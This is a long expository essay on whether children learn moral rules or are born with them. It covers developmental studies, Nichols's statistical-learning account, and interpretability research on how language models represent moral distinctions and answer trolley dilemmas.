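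In 1984, Smetana and colleagues compared abused and neglected preschoolers with other preschoolers, and found that all the groups distinguished moral from conventional offenses in broadly the same way. This suggests that children do not need good parenting to learn the distinction. A nativist could say that they do not need to learn it at all, but the result fits Turiel's explanation equally well, because children see victims cry in every home and playground.

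### Do all cultures draw the line?

Researchers have found similar distinctions among children in Korea, Nigeria and Hong Kong. Nucci and Turiel also questioned children from strict religious communities in the United States. Most of them said that stealing would be wrong even if God commanded it, but that working on the Sabbath would be all right if God had not forbidden it.

The strongest challenge came from a 1987 study in which Richard Shweder and colleagues presented 39 cases to children and adults in Bhubaneswar, India, and Chicago. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar judged it extremely serious for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. They did not think people could simply change this rule, whereas Americans would think they could change a rule about haircuts. Turiel and colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, not about what makes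 something moral, since anyone who believes the son's behavior endangers his father's soul will think it harms the father.

That reply does not explain every finding. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as using an old flag to clean a toilet. American college students mostly treated these as matters of convention or personal choice. Many poorer people, especially in Brazil, said the acts were wrong everywhere, even when they agreed that nobody got hurt. People's answers to the different questions also do not always match. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that adults were far more willing to accept an officer whipping a sailor three hundred years ago than today, although the harm to the sailor was the same.

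These findings weaken Dwyer's argument without refuting it. Children might be born expecting two kinds of rule and then learn which acts belong to each. But if they have to learn that much from experience, the same experience may also teach them that there are two kinds.

### Accidents and intentions

The rule that accidents deserve less blame is a useful test because children seem to adopt it gradually. In 1932, the psychologist Jean Piaget told children about one boy who accidentally broke fifteen cups and another who broke one cup while stealing jam. Younger children often said that the first boy was naughtier because he had broken more. In 2013, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that children come to rely less on outcomes and more on intentions between the ages of about four and eight.

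However, Hamlin reported that eight-month-olds prefer a puppet that tries and fails to help over one that tries and fails to hinder. If both findings are right, babies respond to intentions years before children consistently use them to assign blame. This may be because a child who hears Piaget's story has to keep the boy's intention in mind while thinking about fifteen broken cups. A model meant to resemble children should therefore reproduce their early mistakes as well as the judgments they eventually reach.

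### What do adults say to children?

The psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated in 2000 that American children between two and ten experience parental pressure to change their behavior every six to nine minutes, or about 50 times a day. That would be more than 15,000 times a year. But the figure includes practical instructions such as "Put your shoes on" as well as moral corrections such as "Stop hitting your sister", and it does not measure how often parents give a reason.

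The largest study of moral words in recorded family speech is *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, by Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024). They took 626,407 adult utterances and 384,695 child utterances from CHILDES, the archive that linguists used to train networks on speech to children. They searched for about 2,000 words connected with five areas of morality: care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity. People judged 1,371 of the utterances, and a program used those judgments to classify the rest.

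Words about care and harm made up more than 95% of the moral language of one-year-olds. The share of words about fairness gradually rose to more than 10% by age six. Children talked about cheating more than adults did, while adults talked more about fairness. Adults also used "should" and "must" much more often than children. Arguments about property, such as "No, that's mine", were most common around age three.

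These figures show which moral topics come up, but not what children could learn about them. A child's "help Carrie wash dish" counts as moral language about care, although it contains no judgment. "Don't hit" states a rule but may contain none of the 2,000 words. Ramezani and colleagues also searched the remaining utterances for moral content, but they warn that their program may be less accurate there.

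The researchers also trained simple programs on the classified utterances that identified the moral topics of adults' posts on Twitter and Reddit better than chance. People had labeled the training examples, so this result does not show that a learner could discover the categories from ordinary speech. Recognizing that a post is about harm is also easier than judging whether the harm was justified.

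A much smaller study of CHILDES transcripts found 1,333 conversations that touched on moral matters, all involving one or both of two children aged two and a half to five. It considered how the children used words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", and whether they asked for reasons. Two children are too few to show what is typical, but the number of conversations suggests that moral conversation is not rare.

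*Learning conventions and conventionality through conversation* reviews research on words, objects and social behavior, and finds strong support for the idea that parents give children systematic clues about conventions. None of these studies reports how often adults draw the distinctions that moral nativists care about most, for example by excusing a child because the harm was an accident, or by blaming one child for using another as a means. Premise 4 of the moral argument, that children's experience fits simpler rules equally well, depends on these frequencies.

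Such counts would also need far more recording. A young child is awake for roughly 84 hours a week, so recording one hour a week captures about 1% of the child's waking time. If parents discussed the difference between an accident and a deliberate act once a week, the child would hear about 260 such discussions by age five, and the recordings would include about three of them.

### What transcripts leave out

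The adult utterances in CHILDES include "you wouldn't hurt Adam would you". A reader cannot tell from the words alone whether the speaker was joking, pleading or furious, or whether Adam was already crying. Children may learn much of what they know about right and wrong from this missing information.

Well before they can talk, babies use adults' expressions to decide what to do. In a 1985 experiment by James Sorce and colleagues, one-year-olds came to an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. Of the 19 whose mothers smiled, 14 crossed the glass, while none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did. The danger was physical, but a child could learn that hitting is bad in much the same way, from an angry face.

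Children also react to other people's feelings without training. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more upset at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own. If this is an early form of sympathy, a child who makes someone cry receives an unpleasant signal that no transcript includes.

In 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues asked mothers to record what happened when their toddlers hurt or upset someone. Toddlers whose mothers explained the harm with strong feeling were more likely to try to make amends. The explanations may have caused this, or sympathetic mothers may simply have sympathetic children.

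Play teaches children about rules too. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a made-up game. When a puppet then played it differently, the children protested, and three-year-olds often said what the puppet was supposed to do. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds objected even when they had seen an adult do something only once, with no sign that it was a rule, and someone else then did it differently.

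Young children therefore seem eager to find rules and need very little evidence to do so, which makes it less surprising that they learn moral rules quickly. But they were just as ready to enforce pointless rules about toys, so the bias seems to apply to rules in general, not moral rules in particular.

If a network trained only on transcripts failed to learn a moral distinction, that would prove little about children, because transcripts leave out the crying, the angry faces and the games.

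### Early is not innate, and late is not learned

Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer showed in 1980 that newborns prefer their own mother's voice to another woman's. No baby could inherit knowledge of one particular voice, so newborns must have learned this preference, probably in the womb. Even a preference that appears within days of birth can therefore come from experience. A trait can also appear late without being learned, as puberty does after a decade or so.

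The age at which children pass a test also depends on the test. Smetana's youngest children had to understand a question about what would be all right if there were no rule to show that they distinguish moral rules from conventions. A two-year-old who fails may not have understood the question. The shift toward judging by intentions could come from years of hearing "It was an accident", or from improvements in memory and attention that would happen anyway.

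To separate learning from maturation, researchers need children of the same age who have had different experiences. The comparison of abused and neglected children with others is a rough attempt at this, but the children in both groups had seen people get hurt and had heard adults forbid things. Researchers cannot keep a child from all moral experience, but they can invent a new rule, control every example of it that a learner sees, and find out how the learner generalizes.

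## Statistical learning accounts of moral rules

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues have run experiments of this kind, mostly with adults. Nichols agrees with nativists that the moral rules children learn are subtler than what adults tell them. But he thinks people can learn far more from a few examples through general statistical reasoning than nativists assume. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presented this idea as an alternative both to an innate moral grammar and to the view that emotions produce our moral distinctions. Nichols expanded it in *Rational Rules* (2021) into the most developed empiricist theory of how people learn moral rules.

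### Causing and allowing

An act-based rule forbids people from causing a certain outcome. A consequence-based rule also forbids them from allowing it. Suppose a family has a rule about toys on the stairs. If the rule is act-based, a girl breaks it by leaving her truck there, but not by walking past a truck that her brother left. If it is consequence-based, she breaks it either way.

Under a consequence-based rule against killing, a bystander should minimize deaths, even by pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. An act-based rule forbids the push, because the bystander would cause the man's death but only allow the other five. Many familiar rules seem to be act-based. For example, people are expected to keep their own promises, but they don't usually have to make everyone else keep theirs.

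When a parent scolds a girl for leaving her truck on the stairs, the scolding is consistent with two rules. An act-based rule forbids her only to leave toys there, while a broader rule also forbids her to let toys that others have left stay there. A nativist can say that children are born expecting act-based rules. Nichols thinks children can work out which rule is in force from the examples they see.

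### The size principle

Every violation of the act-based rule also violates the consequence-based one, but not the other way round. Suppose there are four ways of leaving something on the stairs and four ways of failing to remove it. The narrow, act-based rule covers 4 kinds of violation and the broad one covers 8. If every kind of violation is equally likely to come up, a scolding for leaving a truck there is twice as probable under the narrow rule (1/4 against 1/8). As with narrow and broad rules of grammar, each such example doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, so a child who started with even odds would favor it by 32 to 1 after five examples. This is an instance of the size principle, which says that among the hypotheses that fit the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most.

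May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the size principle with dice. A friend owns dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one at random, rolls it 12 times, and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But if she has one of each, the six-sided die is about 460 times as probable as the ten-sided one, because (10/6)¹² ≈ 460. It is only about six times as probable as the seven-sided one, so the principle favors the smaller hypothesis much less strongly when two hypotheses are close in size.

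Young children seem to reason in a similar way about words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, cites an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds took a new word to mean dogs in general when they heard it applied to one Dalmatian, but only Dalmatians when they heard it applied to three. If the word meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence. Psychologists have also used the size principle to model how babies learn patterns of syllables, so it was not invented to explain morality.

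The calculation assumes that under the broad rule, half of the scoldings would be for failing to remove things. But parents may notice a child dropping a truck more readily than a child walking past one. If nine in ten scoldings would be for leaving things there even under the broad rule, each such scolding multiplies the odds by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Five of them would give odds of 1.7 to 1, and the child would need 33 to reach 32 to 1. Children may well hear that many scoldings about hitting, but probably not about rarer offenses.

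May reports that recorded conversations with children support Nichols's assumption that adults often talk only about what the child should or shouldn't do. He also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accept this, since a learner who hears about such cases should adopt a broader rule, but he then has to explain how people learn both sorts of rule.

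### Why one example can be enough

On these figures, a single example should leave a learner favoring the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Yet Nichols and his colleagues found that after one example, in which someone violated an unfamiliar rule by intentionally causing an outcome, people inferred that the rule was act-based. In word learning, by contrast, the children who saw a single Dalmatian chose the broader meaning. Unless people think there are vastly more ways to allow an outcome than to cause it, they must have expected an act-based rule before they saw any example.

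The expectation that a new rule will be act-based could be innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn it, because most of the rules they meet are act-based. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term "overhypothesis" for this kind of general expectation. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one color in each will draw a single marble from a new bag and guess that the rest are the same color. The earlier bags didn't show which color the new bag would hold, but they gave reason to expect that its marbles would all match.

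A formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how fast such an expectation could grow. If a learner starts with no idea what share of rules are act-based, and the first n rules all are, the probability that the next one is act-based is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 80% after three rules and 95% after twenty, or odds of 21 to 1. One example of someone causing the outcome then doubles those odds to 42 to 1.

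Ayars and Nichols tested the idea in three studies:

- In the first, some people learned three act-based rules and others learned three consequence-based ones. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a further, new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome.
- In the second, people learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to expect another.
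- In the third, people read examples of laws. Some of the laws applied only to what people did on purpose, and others also punished accidents, which lawyers call strict liability. People who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

The results show that people's expectations respond to evidence, but they don't show where the expectation of act-based rules came from. An innate expectation could be just as flexible as a learned one. The participants had already learned a great many rules, and adding three more to the total would hardly have changed their expectations, so they probably treated the experiment's rules as a separate system, as children do when they start at a new school.

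Ayars and Nichols therefore conclude only that people might learn the bias. A better test would be to look for the bias in very young children, who know few rules, or in people who grew up with many rules about outcomes. The small-scale societies that give less weight to intentions would be a good place to start.

### What nobody has forbidden

No matter how many rules children learn, those rules don't cover most of the things they could do. A child who has heard "Don't play in the living room" hasn't been told whether playing in the kitchen is allowed. The child could assume that whatever is not explicitly forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty. The opposite assumption, called residual prohibition, is that whatever is not explicitly allowed is forbidden. In Mikhail's theory, such a principle is part of an innate moral grammar.

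Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), argued that people can infer either principle from the way someone teaches them rules. Suppose a household forbids 3 activities out of 20. A helpful parent will name those 3 rather than the 17 that are allowed. A child who hears only prohibitions can therefore guess that prohibitions are the exception, and a child who hears only permissions can guess that permissions are.

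Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated this experiment with 120 adults and ran a simpler version with 103 children aged four to six. The team included both Mikhail, a leading nativist, and Nichols, a leading empiricist. Participants heard about mice on a farm that had four barns and only two rules, which concerned the red and yellow barns. They then had to say whether a mouse could visit the green barn.

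| Visits to the red and yellow barns are | Adults' average rating for the green barn (1 = not permissible, 6 = permissible) | Children who said the green barn was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1.9 | 11 of 34 |
| Forbidden | 5.7 | 25 of 35 |
| Required | 4.0 | 10 of 33 |

Adults drew almost exactly the conclusions that Nichols and Gaus predicted. Children tended toward the same conclusions when they heard permissions or prohibitions, but when they heard that mice *had* to visit two barns, most thought the green barn was forbidden. Adults were divided about whether it was, and their average response did not differ reliably from the midpoint of the scale.

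*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that until about age five, children who learned prohibitions tended to think new actions were also forbidden. This would be surprising if children were born with a working principle of liberty. But the younger children heard the same rules as the older ones and drew a different conclusion, so the evidence in the experiment cannot fully explain the result either. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be strict about rules in general, or may confuse what is permitted with what is possible.

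Researchers have to use unfamiliar rules, such as one about visiting a barn, because their participants already know the real moral rules. The barn rule isn't a moral one. This is consistent with Nichols's view that people learn all rules by the same general methods, but it leaves open whether they learn not to hurt others in this way.

### Whom a rule covers

The size principle can also explain why people think some rules apply only to certain groups. If members of one group committed every known violation of a rule, the smaller hypothesis is that the rule applies only to that group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed people violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups. The 480 adults adjusted their views about whom the rule covered to fit the evidence, and so did children aged seven and eight. Children aged five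 and six usually thought the rule applied to everyone, whatever the evidence. Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than an unbiased statistical learner would, so they may be biased toward inclusive rules.

These ages are a difficulty for Nichols because children distinguish moral rules from conventions by three and a half and, by some reports, judge the switch and footbridge cases differently at three. If they cannot use statistics to work out a rule's scope until they are seven, they probably learned those earlier distinctions by other means. He can reply that the task was hard for reasons unrelated to statistics, and that three-year-olds already apply the size principle when learning a word for Dalmatians. But learning what a word refers to may be much easier than learning whom a rule applies to.

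Nichols also has an explanation of why people treat some rules as universal. A child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month may assume this is true everywhere, until people in films call July a summer month. The child can then conclude that each claim is true in its own part of the world. Similarly, he argues, children who find that everybody condemns stealing will think it wrong everywhere, while children who meet disagreement about marrying cousins will think that whether it is wrong depends on where you live. The explanation works less well for abortion, since people know that others disagree about it and still don't think the answer depends on where you live.

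### Learning whose welfare counts

Children also have to learn how much they owe to different people, which is a matter of degree. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model of this. In a slightly simplified form, it assumes that person i values an outcome at

Uᵢ = (1 − γ)Rᵢ + γ Σ αᵢⱼRⱼ

R is the welfare each person gets from the outcome, γ is how much i cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ is how much i cares about a particular person j. The sum runs over everyone except i. The model calculates αᵢⱼ by adding up weights for the relationships between i and j, plus a term for personal feelings. The six principles cover oneself, relatives, one's own group, all people, people one trades favors with, and members of a wider cooperative community.

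Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.2 to all people and a further 0.3 to relatives. Her brother then counts for 0.5 and a stranger for 0.2. She would rather give her brother 10 units of welfare (0.5 × 10 = 5) than give a stranger 15 (0.2 × 15 = 3), but she would help the stranger instead if the stranger gained more than 25. A child who saw her give her brother 10 units rather than give a stranger 15, but give a stranger 30 rather than give her brother 10, could infer that she values her brother's welfare between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a stranger's. In the model, people's choices are partly random, so each choice makes some weights more probable without ruling the others out.

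Learning about relationships is more efficient than learning about individuals because a child who knows how the woman treats relatives in general can predict how she will treat a cousin nobody has met. The learner in the model also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so watching one member provides some information about the rest.

The researchers tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its relatives and its own group. It quickly worked out those people's values but stayed quite unsure about the other group's. This shows that the method can work when the learner's assumptions are right, as they were here because the simulated people chose according to the same six principles the learner was looking for. Real children's assumptions may not match how the people around them make choices.

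Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their approach to principles and parameters, but their weights can take any value, which suits cultural differences of degree, such as the range of offers in the ultimatum game.

Because people can know what others value without sharing those values, the model includes two motives for changing one's own weights. Learners move their weights toward those of people they care about, as a child might with a parent. They also adjust their weights to fit their own attachments, so someone who comes to love a member of another group may begin to value the whole group more. If people only copied one another, values would gradually average out and nobody would come up with new ones. The second motive might help explain why attitudes to same-sex marriage changed so fast. May makes a similar point about Americans who found out that a child or friend was gay. He doubts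 that Nichols's theory can explain such changes, because the theory relies mostly on what adults tell children.

People can also learn from how their choices turn out. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants. Participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and weighing costs and benefits favored the other, and they saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they shifted toward whichever approach had produced better results. Nichols argues that rewards and punishments alone cannot explain how people acquire moral rules, since parents can simply state a rule. That seems right, but parents rarely spell out the exceptions, and May thinks children may learn those partly from good and bad experiences.

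### What the learner starts with

Critics object that Nichols assumes much of what a theory of moral learning should explain. A child who cannot tell causing from allowing cannot consider an act-based rule. To apply the size principle, the child needs the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong, and candidate rules to compare. Nichols admits he does not explain where these concepts come from. He calls his theory empiricist because the learning procedures are general-purpose.

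For most of the concepts, this is a good answer, since nativists accept that notions such as intention and cause are not specifically moral. "Wrong" is harder to explain this way, because no number of examples of wrong acts would help a child who did not already understand that some acts are against the rules. But children also protest when a puppet plays a made-up game incorrectly, so they may start with a general concept of a rule. Lopez, who worked on the 2016 paper with Nichols, thinks that children probably have innate social and normative capacities, but that these are not restricted to morality.

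The list of candidate rules is a bigger problem. In the experiments, people mostly chose between two readings that the researchers had in mind, but a real scolding has many features that could be part of a rule. If a boy's parents happen to scold him for hitting five times, always on a weekday, the size principle favors "no hitting on weekdays" over "no hitting" by (7/5)⁵, or about 5 to 1. Children don't draw this conclusion, so something other than the size principle must lead them to ignore the day of the week.

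Suppose an act has ten yes-or-no features, and a rule can require, exclude or ignore each one. There are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules. Varied examples eliminate most of them. If the acts that adults condemn differ in seven of the features, a rule that covers them all must ignore those seven, which leaves only 2³ = 8 rules. The size principle then favors the narrowest of the eight, which requires all three features that the examples share.

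Nichols explains the doctrine of double effect in the same way as act-based rules. The harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee. If adults mostly condemn intended harms, such as making a classmate cry to create a diversion, the learner should adopt a rule against intended harm only. But if nearly all the condemned acts also involve physical contact, the size principle favors a rule against intended harm *by contact*. Nichols therefore needs children to encounter enough cases of people using others without touching them, so the missing count of such cases matters as much to his theory as to the nativists'.

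A related complaint is that Nichols chose easy cases. Ordinary morality and law also include self-defense, honest mistakes, duress, provocation, negligence and a duty to rescue. A rule with an exception counts fewer acts as violations than the same rule without one, so the size principle favors adding exceptions until some example rules them out. It does not favor plausible exceptions, such as self-defense, over arbitrary ones, such as Sundays. Prior learning might teach children which exceptions are plausible, just as it might teach them to expect act-based rules, but this part of the theory is still mostly undeveloped.

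Critics also note that Nichols shows how children could learn a rule, but not that they actually learn it that way. His account is a fair reply to nativists who say that general-purpose learning could not produce the rule at all. Most nativists, though, claim only that such learning is unlikely to produce the rule from the experience children really have. To answer them, Nichols would need records of what particular children heard and when their judgments changed.

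The list of candidate rules may therefore still contain a good deal of innate structure, though not all of it would be nativism as defined here. Nichols has made innate moral *rules* look unnecessary in some simple cases, including the preference for act-based rules. He has not explained why children pay attention to intentions and victims but not to the day of the week. They might do so because intentions and distress matter in the rest of their lives, which would favor empiricism, or because they are born expecting rules about how people treat one another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave more room for nativism. They supply the six principles in advance, say that sensitivity to them could be innate or learned, and treat the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as a universal part of human morality that nobody has to infer.

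May suggests that Nichols's theory could also be tested with AI systems. If they do not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that might count against the theory. As in the grammar experiments, a success would be more informative than a failure, because it would show that a learner could pick out the relevant features without being given a short list of rules to choose from.

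## Moral distinctions in models trained on ordinary text

Nobody gives a language model a short list of moral rules to choose from, so it comes close to the kind of learner needed to test Nichols's theory. Researchers have looked for moral distinctions in many ordinary models, mostly for reasons unrelated to nativism, and have found many. How much we can infer about children from these findings depends on the text the models were trained on.

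### Reading and changing a model's activity

Researchers can probe for moral distinctions much as others have probed for grammatical ones. They feed the model pairs such as "He robbed the baker" and "He thanked the baker" and record the long list of numbers, h, that one of its layers produces. The probe then calculates

w · h + b

A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It labels a sentence "moral content" if the total is positive and "neutral" if it is negative. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains the distinction in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity, so researchers can compare, for example, the directions for cruelty and disloyalty.

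Researchers can check whether the model uses the distinction by replacing the activity h with h + αv, which shifts it along a direction v with strength α. They can also switch off a component, or copy its output for one sentence into the model's processing of another.

### Five kinds of moral content

Haidt and Joseph's proposal of a few innate areas of moral concern grew into Moral Foundations Theory, which usually lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for these areas in seven base models and their post-trained versions. For each area, they averaged a model's activity over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average activity over contrasting ones. The difference gave a direction for each area, which they then tested on Reddit posts that people had labeled.

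The base models separated all five areas, so the distinctions do not depend on post-training. Post-training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others. Care became more distinct in one Llama model, while all five areas became less distinct in one Qwen model.

However, the separation was modest. The researchers guarantee only that a model's activity would rank a post about the relevant area above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also measured each area at whichever layer separated it best, which makes the separation look stronger.

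Yu and colleagues got a more impressive result when they intervened by pushing a model's activity along one of the directions. The model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and area, so the models were using this information.

Moral Foundations Theory treats five areas of morality as innate, but these models learned from text to tell them apart. However, the researchers chose the areas and sorted the examples into them. A learner can evidently pick up these categories, but this doesn't show that it would divide morality this way on its own.

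### When the distinctions appear

The developers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, published 37 snapshots of its early training, one for every 1,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on all of them:

| The two sentences differ in | Example | Step at which probes reach 70% | Score using individual words only |
|---|---|---|---|
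| One morally loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | excellent / terrible food | 2,000 | 80% |
| A milder word that changes the moral meaning | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammar | She handed the finished report / finished the report | 6,000 | 59% |

The last column shows how well a program could do on each test if it saw only which words each sentence contained. The model passed earlier on the tests where such a program could do better. Reblitz-Richardson warns that this may fully explain the order, so passing the moral test before the grammar test doesn't establish that the model learned morality before grammar.

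Another test gives better evidence that the model combines words into a moral meaning. The sentences with milder words came in four types, depending on whether the moral difference lay in the motive, the target, the consequence or someone's role. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth, which shared almost none of its crucial words with the others. With the finished model, the probes got 85% right, compared with 60% for the program that used only individual words. In the snapshots, the probes' score rose from near chance to 78% by step 5,000.

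Even these early steps involve far more language than a young child hears. The first 1,000 of the 36,000 steps covered about 2 billion of the roughly 76 billion tokens, which is roughly thirty times as many words as a child in a talkative family hears by age five.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson used the same snapshots to compare the directions for six moral areas, the usual five plus liberty. He measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.06 before training to 0.31 by step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29, so the areas were distinct but related. In the finished model, the average was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic. The moral areas may be similar because they have something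 moral in common, or only because they all involve emotionally charged sentences.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The results showed no sign of this, but the test was weak. Six areas can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split would match the prediction perfectly one time in ten.

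### The same components for manners and morals

Probes can show that a model distinguishes moral content without showing that any part of the model is devoted to moral judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) looks for such parts. It points out that a prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral subject, asks for a verdict, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these.

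To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases about different standards:

| Standard | Better / worse version |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Manners | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
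| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |

Other pairs described a thing, such as a good or bad harvest, without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that the raters mostly agreed on. They gave each phrase, followed by either "is morally" or just "is", to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A model's score was the total probability it gave to 14 words such as "right" and "acceptable", minus the total for 14 words such as "wrong".

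The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on "Mocking a crying child", replaced one head's output with its output for "Comforting a crying child", and measured how much the score changed. They had already used an earlier set of phrases to identify the ten heads in each model that seemed most specialized for moral prompts.

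On the new pairs, those heads were not specialized for moral phrases. With "morally" in the prompt, their share of the total effect was the same for moral phrases as for phrases about the other four standards (a ratio of 1.00, plus or minus about 0.08). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral phrases (0.90). When the researchers switched the heads off by fixing each one's output at its average, the models' preference for the better version fell by 23% for moral phrases and 28% for the others.

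The heads also mattered for sentences the team had not written. Liga and colleagues took 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a widely used test. Half were acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half were not, such as smothering a crying baby. Switching off the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the gap between the scores of the acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

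These heads also matter when no rule of conduct is involved. Without the word "morally", they mattered as much for "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair" as for phrases about manners or prudence. They seem to help with judgments about what is good or bad for people in general.

When the researchers compared moral prompts with neutral ones in one Llama model, most of the difference came from how the prompts were set up, because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral ones. A study that stopped at this comparison would have classed 442 of the 512 heads as specific to moral prompts and could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

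The models represented morality as a separate category. When completing prompts such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of", they favored the raters' chosen standard 81 to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all. Some models also responded more strongly to leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened than to leaving one's own unfastened.

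The evidence is limited. The phrases were short and in English, and the models were much smaller than the best current ones. The ten heads account for only part of each verdict, and they clearly mattered in only about half of the models when the task was to choose between option A and option B. Still, searches of individual neurons and directions of activity showed the same broad pattern of shared machinery with small effects specific to morality.

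### Is there a separate moral faculty?

Hauser and colleagues proposed that general abilities analyze an act and a moral faculty then turns the analysis into a verdict. In these models, the attention heads that help produce moral verdicts also help produce verdicts about rudeness and carelessness. A system can therefore give sensible answers to many moral questions without a component dedicated to moral verdicts, which supports Mallon's complaint that shared judgments are poor evidence for a shared moral faculty.

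People may still have such a faculty, because a brain may be organized quite differently from a transformer. Liga and colleagues take no position on this.

Whether a faculty is separate is also a different question from whether it is innate. Adult readers have a small brain region that responds especially to written words, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced it. If the researchers had found heads devoted to morality, an empiricist could still have attributed them to training. Conversely, an innate bias could direct children's attention to victims and intentions without leaving a separate moral component in the adult brain.

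The phrases were also easy to judge. People can see that mocking a crying child is worse than comforting one without distinguishing means from side effects. The best-known poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about morality depends on harder cases, where that distinction matters.

### Models and the trolley

Early tests of chatbots on such cases are now mainly of historical interest. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4 and three other models, which often followed the human pattern but tended to exaggerate it. For *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), another team asked GPT-4 to write new dilemmas. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart, so the team had to specify the causal structure first.

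More recent models' answers to the switch case mostly match people's. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. All five permitted pulling the lever, which kills one person but saves five. Their answers differed on 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge case.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four older OpenAI models 100 times on each wording of each case. The table shows how often they said yes:

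| Model | Lever, case described in full | Push, case described in full | Lever, "Is it morally permissible?" | Push, "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| o3 | 94% | 43% | 97% | 9% |

All four models favored pulling the lever over pushing the man, as people do. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 65% of the human sample approved of pulling the lever and 27% of pushing the man. But the models' approval of the push depended heavily on the wording. GPT-4o-mini's answers are especially hard to interpret, because it also answered "yes" to the lever when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". When the prompt only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 30% of the time on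 one day and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or something else outside the model.

Models may also exaggerate the related human tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) reports that a 2025 experiment found this bias to be stronger in models than in people, but the experiment used only 13 pairs of stories.

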